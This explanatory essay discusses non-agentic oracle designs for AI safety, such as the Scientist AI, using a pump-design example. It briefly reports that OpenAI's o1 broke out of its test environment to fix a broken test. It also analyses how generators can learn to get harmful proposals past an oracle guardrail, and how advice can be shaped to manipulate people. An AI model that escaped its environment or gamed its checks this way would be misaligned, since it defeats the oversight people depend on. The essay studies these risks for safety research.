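Feedback from deployed answers can distort forecasts even when the only reward is accuracy. Suppose a pump without a fan has a 20% risk of leaking, pumps with fans never leak, and the farm fits a fan whenever the published forecast is at least 25%. If the forecast is 20%, the farm fits no fan, and the average Brier penalty is 0.16. If the forecast is 25%, the farm fits a fan, nothing leaks, and the penalty is 0.0625. Training on these penalties would produce a predictor that overstates the risk, because a pump with a fan is easier to predict.

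The Scientist AI would avoid this by treating publication as an action and asking the predictor about its effects. The predictor should answer that the risk is 20% if the published forecast is below 25%, and zero otherwise. The surrounding software then publishes 20%, the only forecast that would be accurate once published. In other cases, there might be several such forecasts or none, and the software has to choose by explicit rules that people can audit. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing the forecast that commits to the least about the future. They also say that getting accurate answers to such hypothetical questions is an open problem.

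Bengio and colleagues let developers learn from deployment. Developers can add what happened to the farm's pumps to the dataset for a later training run, as ordinary records, but they may not keep or discard a predictor because of those results. This could be difficult for a company. If it trains three versions and keeps the one whose pumps sold best, it has selected for consequences, even though each training run followed the rules. It would have to use fixed test data to choose between versions instead.

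### An oracle that cannot seek experiments

An oracle that never seeks out experiments may learn more slowly than an agent that does, and it may be unable to settle some causal questions. Suppose records show that 5% of thick-walled pumps and 15% of thin-walled pumps leak. Thicker walls might prevent leaks, or the customers who buy thick-walled pumps might service them better, with the wall making no difference. If nobody recorded the servicing, both explanations fit the data equally well, and more records of the same kind won't show which is correct.

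Fornasiere and colleagues accept this consequence. When two theories fit the past equally well, their system averages over both and has no goal of finding out which is right. If the two explanations of the leaks are equally likely, it would predict a 10% chance of a leak after thickening the wall of a poorly serviced thin-walled pump, halfway between 5% and 15%. This estimate reflects the uncertainty, but the engineer still doesn't know whether to pay for thicker walls. Thickening the walls of 100 poorly serviced pumps and counting the leaks would probably show which explanation is right. Five leaks would favour the explanation that predicts 5% by about 160 to 1.

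The objection is stronger for science in general than for engineering with a simulator. An engineer who changes only the wall thickness in a simulation is already running an experiment. An oracle can also learn causes from past data, which contain many experiments that people ran for their own reasons. The oracle has difficulty when the simulator leaves out the relevant cause, such as how customers maintain their pumps, and nobody has tested that cause's effects.

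Bengio and colleagues reply that people, or software whose goals are written down and open to audit, can search databases, run simulations and carry out tests, so the predictor doesn't have to. New documents have to go through the same rewriting as the training data, and the predictor can then use them as context without being retrained. Bengio also describes the system as a theoretical scientist that only tries to understand existing data, and adds that people could later use it to plan experiments.

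The reply answers the claim that an oracle can never settle causal questions, since somebody else can run the 100-pump test and give the oracle the results. It is less convincing about speed. An agent trained by trial and error can learn to experiment well from its own results. In the Scientist AI, that skill would have to come from people, from a fixed formula such as information gain, or from a separate learned component rewarded only for improving the honest objective. Bengio and colleagues leave the design of such a component to future work and report no experiments comparing it with an agent. They also acknowledge that the complete system may be an agent even if the predictor is not.

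## Using a non-agentic oracle inside a design process

An oracle can rate a pump housing, but an engineer or a program has to propose the housing first. That step introduces the goal that the oracle lacks, along with many of the remaining risks.

### Three ways to propose a design

Suppose the oracle can predict whether any housing will keep its seal below 120 °C for a year. It approves every housing that works, but it also wrongly approves 1 in 1,000 of those that don't. The engineer's confidence in an approval should then depend on the fraction of proposed housings that work.

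| Share of proposals that work | Average number of proposals per working design | Share of approved designs that work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in a million | 1 million | 0.1% |

The simplest proposer is an engineer who sketches a housing, asks the oracle about it and revises the sketch. At five minutes a question, the engineer can ask about 100 questions in a working day. If one sketch in ten works, the engineer will find about ten good housings, and nearly all the approvals will be right. Keeping the goal in the engineer's head helps because the engineer may notice problems that nobody wrote down, such as a housing with no room for a spanner. But the oracle answers only what it is asked, so an engineer who never asks whether the coolant corrodes the pipes won't find out. The engineer also sees few designs. If one housing in a million is outstanding,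 100 random tries have a 0.01% chance of including one.

A simple optimiser can try many more designs. It changes the wall thickness and rib positions, calls the oracle and keeps whatever scores better. The goal is now a line of code, such as "the coolest seal for under 4 kg of aluminium". If the oracle answers in a thousandth of a second, a million questions take about 17 minutes. But if only one proposal in a million works, the oracle will wrongly approve about 1,000 housings for each one it rightly approves. For nine in ten approvals to be right, it could wrongly approve only about 1 in 9 million faulty housings. A better search method would need fewer questions but would still favour housings that the oracle overrates, a problem called the optimiser's curse. However, this program can only change a few dimensions of a housing, so the worst it can produce is a bad pump, which a prototype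 test may catch.

The third proposer is a capable AI generator that has learned from the engineering literature. It might suggest a new coolant, different control software or a maintenance contract. Its goals come from its instructions and from whatever its training rewarded, and the two may differ. If half its proposals work, the engineer needs only two, on average, to get a working design. But each proposal requires more questions, such as whether the coolant is poisonous or the software can be hacked, because a new idea can affect more things. At 200 questions per proposal, a working design takes 400. Training the generator on the oracle's approvals could add millions more, and the generator may learn to make proposals that the oracle wrongly approves.

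### The debate over oracles and tools

*Thinking inside the box*, a 2012 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, examines ways to control an oracle and finds considerable difficulties even when the system only answers questions. The paper considers a superintelligent system whose goals may be flawed. Bengio and colleagues describe this work as an attempt to contain a fully formed superintelligence. They want instead to train a predictor that is very unlikely to develop preferences at all.

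Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed another alternative in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, an AI safety organisation. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his example of Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver free to ignore it. *Tools versus agents* quotes his general definitions, in which both a tool and an agent calculate which action would maximise some quantity, but the tool summarises the result for the user while the agent carries out the action. The pump optimiser fits this definition of a tool as long as it is not connected to the foundry.

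In another example from the same post, a user asks an AI to prevent human suffering, and the AI comes up with two plans, killing everyone and curing all diseases. Both would end suffering, so a tool's safety depends on how well it ranks such plans and how well the user understands them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, replied that Karnofsky's outline left the four hardest parts unspecified. The AI would have to work out what the user wants, predict consequences, find a good plan without checking every possible one, and explain it. A safe agent needs most of the same abilities. Explanation is especially difficult. The chess computer Deep Blue could justify a move only with a search tree of billions of move sequences, which no player could read. Rewarding the AI for explanations that people understand creates new problems. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter,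 a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The AI answers that death is certain, the patient despairs and dies, and the forecast proves accurate at no cost. Yudkowsky accepted that a planning oracle might still be the right design, but he did not think this was obvious.

Consequence-invariant training partly addresses the example of the patient, because it never rewards a predictor for what its listeners do. But the training doesn't make a complicated design easier to explain.

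*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* adds an economic argument to the earlier one about learning. If a person's decisions take up half the time in a process, even infinitely fast software can only double the speed of the process, so competitors will remove the person. The essay also describes chess played by people with computer help. People contributed a great deal at first, but from around 2007 their mistakes increasingly lost them games.

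This pressure is strong in share trading, where microseconds matter, but weaker in pump design. If casting and testing a prototype takes 30 days and the engineer's review takes one, removing the engineer saves about 3% of the time. For designs that exist only as software, the saving could be much larger.

Planning itself also creates pressure toward agency. *Tools want to become agents* points out that a tool seeking the best use of its owner's resources should consider the AI as one of those resources, and often the most effective. A planning tool asked how to prevent leaks might recommend letting the AI control the pump's speed every minute. An oracle that only rates housings cannot suggest this.

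*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs behave more like agents as developers train them to be more effective. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. The argument fits models that developers reward for completing tasks, but the Scientist AI's designers rule out that kind of training for their predictor.

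### Drexler's services

Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that AI could provide engineering design as a set of services. One component discusses the request with the customer, and another turns it into a technical specification. The core of the system then generates, simulates and scores candidate designs, and a library stores earlier results. No component has the task of optimising the state of the world. Drexler notes that human engineers divide the work in much the same way, and that a single agent would have to do the same tasks internally.

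Drexler also explains how to get useful advice from an oracle without encouraging manipulation. Suppose an adviser can either describe housing A plainly or exaggerate the merits of housing B. The customer accepts A 60% of the time and gains \$10,000 by doing so, or accepts B 95% of the time and gains \$8,000. If developers train the adviser on average results, exaggerating B scores higher (\$7,600 versus \$6,000). If they train it on results *given that the customer accepts*, describing A plainly scores higher (\$10,000 versus \$8,000), and the adviser gains nothing by persuading anyone.

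Drexler warns that competition could undo this, because a company that measures success by demand will favour advice that people like. He also expects people to keep control of major strategic decisions. An AI that can make excellent decisions can also offer excellent options, and choosing among them need not take long.

### Most plans fail

*What’s Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* challenges the idea that an AI is safe if it only outputs plans. It is a partly fictionalised dialogue between its author and the alignment researcher John Wentworth, and its example is asking an oracle for a plan to cure cancer. The argument runs as follows:

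1. The number of possible plans is enormous, and most of them don't work.
2. Most of the plans that do work involve gathering resources and power, because these help with almost any difficult task.
3. Human values take far more information to specify than "gather resources", so most of these plans would conflict with them.
4. A search for a plan that works will therefore probably find a harmful one, even if the searcher is an oracle with no wishes of its own.

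The dialogue raises two difficulties with having someone read the plans and reject the bad ones. The reader may not recognise a harmful plan, and may have to read a great many plans to find a good one. If one plan in 10,000 both works and is harmless, and each takes an hour to read, finding one takes about five years of full-time work. Training the oracle to produce only reasonable-looking plans might just make the harm harder to spot.

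The argument is right that danger can come from a search as well as from an agent. Its count of plans is less convincing, because the count predicts the result only if the search samples working plans roughly evenly. A generator trained on existing pumps, for example, starts from designs that people found acceptable, though its proposals may become less familiar as the task gets harder.

In reply, one commenter replaced "cure cancer" with other tasks, from beating a chess grandmaster to taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same structure each time, yet chess programs play very well without being dangerous. The argument is therefore incomplete without an explanation of which tasks are hard enough for it to apply, which the dialogue doesn't give.

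Another commenter suggested that risk depends mostly on how difficult a task is and how entangled it is with the wider world. Chess is easy and isolated. Proving the Riemann hypothesis is hard but isolated, so a safe system could probably do it. Starting a billion-dollar company is both hard and entangled.

Other commenters explained why isolation helps. The designers of a chess program can list every legal move and state exactly what counts as winning, but a general AI that knows about the outside world might win by blackmailing the grandmaster. Choosing a pump's wall thickness is nearly as isolated as chess, whereas choosing its coolant involves the water supply, and asking for "fewer leaks worldwide" involves nearly everything. Engineers can therefore lower the risk by restricting what the generator may propose, but they will miss good ideas outside those limits.

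According to a longer comment, people often can't write down a full plan in advance. Suppose a research programme has 20 rounds of experiments with three possible results each. A plan that covers every case needs about 3.5 billion branches, while a researcher who reacts to each result follows only one. The comment predicts that an oracle asked for such a plan will fail, propose running another reasoning system, or ask for new observations at every step and return one action at a time. In the last two cases, its users must make sure that whatever does the ongoing reasoning is safe. The comment allows that a cancer cure might be simple enough to avoid this problem, perhaps through huge amounts of trial and error. A finished drawing of a pump housing also avoids it, because the foundry can follow the drawing without making new strategic decisions.

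### A generator against its checker

The Scientist AI uses the third arrangement internally, with a generator that suggests ideas and an estimator that evaluates them. Fornasiere and colleagues compare this to proof systems, in which a limited but trusted verifier can make good use of arguments from a powerful but untrusted prover. The comparison works best when the verifier never accepts a false proof. A correct checker for formal proofs meets this condition, so even a million bad attempts do no harm. A learned oracle will sometimes approve a bad idea, and more attempts give it more chances to do so.

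If the oracle wrongly approves a share $f$ of harmful proposals, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ harmful proposals gets through is

$$1-(1-f)^n.$$

With $f$ at 1 in 1,000, the chance is 1% after 10 proposals, 63% after 1,000 and nearly 100% after 10,000.

This can happen without the generator intending to deceive. If developers reward it for approvals, a good design and a wrongly approved one earn the same reward, and training will favour whichever is easier to find. In the aerofoil searches described earlier, ordinary optimisers found impossible shapes in this way.

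A search for the cheapest design is especially likely to select the oracle's mistakes about harm, because safety often costs money. Suppose an engineer asks for the cheapest coolant that the oracle classifies as safe for the local water supply. There are 50 safe coolants at \$9 a litre or more, and 2,000 poisonous ones at under \$5. If the oracle has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly approving each poisonous coolant, there is an 86% chance that it approves at least one. If it does, the search will choose a poisonous coolant, because it is cheaper than any of the safe ones.

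A generator that can make many attempts weakens one argument for the Scientist AI's safety bound. Bengio and colleagues expect dangerous predictors to be rare because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, but a generator can find the errors it needs by trying repeatedly. Suppose a harmful project needs five separate approvals, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrongly given. If the generator makes one attempt at each, the chance of getting all five is one in a million billion. If it can make 1,000 different attempts at each, the chance is about 10%. This could happen even if the predictor is perfectly honest and its errors are ordinary and scattered.

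A generator that keeps revising its proposals until the guardrail passes them also puts optimization pressure on the definition of harm. Bengio and colleagues say that an imperfect definition is enough for their purposes, because it affects only the guardrail and their analysis. But they also write that defining harm well enough to "stand up to optimization pressure" would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself.

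Uncertainty margins help with small errors. Suppose the engineer will accept a 5% risk, and the oracle's estimates are within 2 percentage points of the ideal Bayesian answer for 99.9% of questions. If the engineer accepts only designs with an estimated risk below 3%, the ideal estimate for any accepted design will be below 5%, provided the question is among that 99.9%. Bengio and colleagues propose margins of this type. But the oracle's errors may be much larger on the remaining 0.1% of questions, and a strong search for designs that pass the threshold is likely to find those errors.

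The system can avoid some of these larger errors by abstaining, which means declining to give a prediction and falling back on a safe default, such as the coolant that the factory already uses. If the oracle abstained on 19 of every 20 poisonous coolants that it would otherwise have approved, the chance of approving at least one would fall from 86% to about 10%. It would probably also abstain on some safe new coolants, so the engineer would have to test those or give them up. Abstention also doesn't prevent errors that the oracle makes with confidence.

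The people running the process could also reduce the chance to about 10% by limiting the generator to 100 of the poisonous coolants, chosen at random. They can reward the generator for results from simulations or physical tests instead of the oracle's approval, and keep a separate test for the final candidate. Fornasiere and colleagues are still evaluating the components of their system, and they base their case for the combination on its design, not on measurements of how often a generator gets bad proposals past the estimator.

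### From predictor to agent

The engineer can also do without a separate generator and use the oracle's answers to choose actions. Yoshua Bengio described this to the interviewer Robert Wiblin in April 2026. He accepted that the world is demanding agents, and said that an honest predictor would first be used as a guardrail around agents that people don't trust. The next step would be to ask it how likely each action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. A program that always takes the action with the highest probability has a policy, and is therefore an agent.

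Suppose a pump has to fill a tank by noon without overheating its seal. The oracle gives a 69% chance of achieving both at full speed and an 86% chance at half speed, so the program chooses half speed. The oracle has no preference between the speeds, and the goal appears only in the question put to it. But the complete system selects actions for their consequences, which makes it goal-directed by Fornasiere and colleagues' definition. Premise 5 is therefore true of the complete system, though not of the oracle.

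Choosing among three speeds every hour takes 72 questions a day, whereas comparing every possible plan for the whole day would take about 282 billion. But each answer in the hourly method depends on what the program will do later, so the predictor has to forecast the behaviour of a system it is part of.

People could also get plans from a predictor by asking what an expert would do in their position. Fornasiere and colleagues would block this by limiting public users to factual questions that are not about the behaviour of agents. They give the example of someone asking how an expert chemist would make LSD, but the rule would also prevent an engineer from asking what housing an expert would design.

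Bengio told Wiblin that the same kind of mathematics can provide the same kind of guarantee for an agent, if developers train the predictor in a modified way. The guarantee in the paper that Bengio and colleagues published three months later doesn't cover agents built around the predictor. He also told Wiblin that somebody could simply remove the guardrail.

If the argument for the predictor is sound, an agent built on it would still have some advantages over one trained by reward. Its forecasts would be unlikely to serve a hidden goal, and people could read its intended goal in the program's code and questions. But the agent would act on the predictor's ordinary mistakes, and by always taking the highest-scoring action, it would favour actions whose risks the predictor underestimates. A guarantee for the agent would therefore have to limit both the predictor's errors on the actions the search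 selects and the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor.
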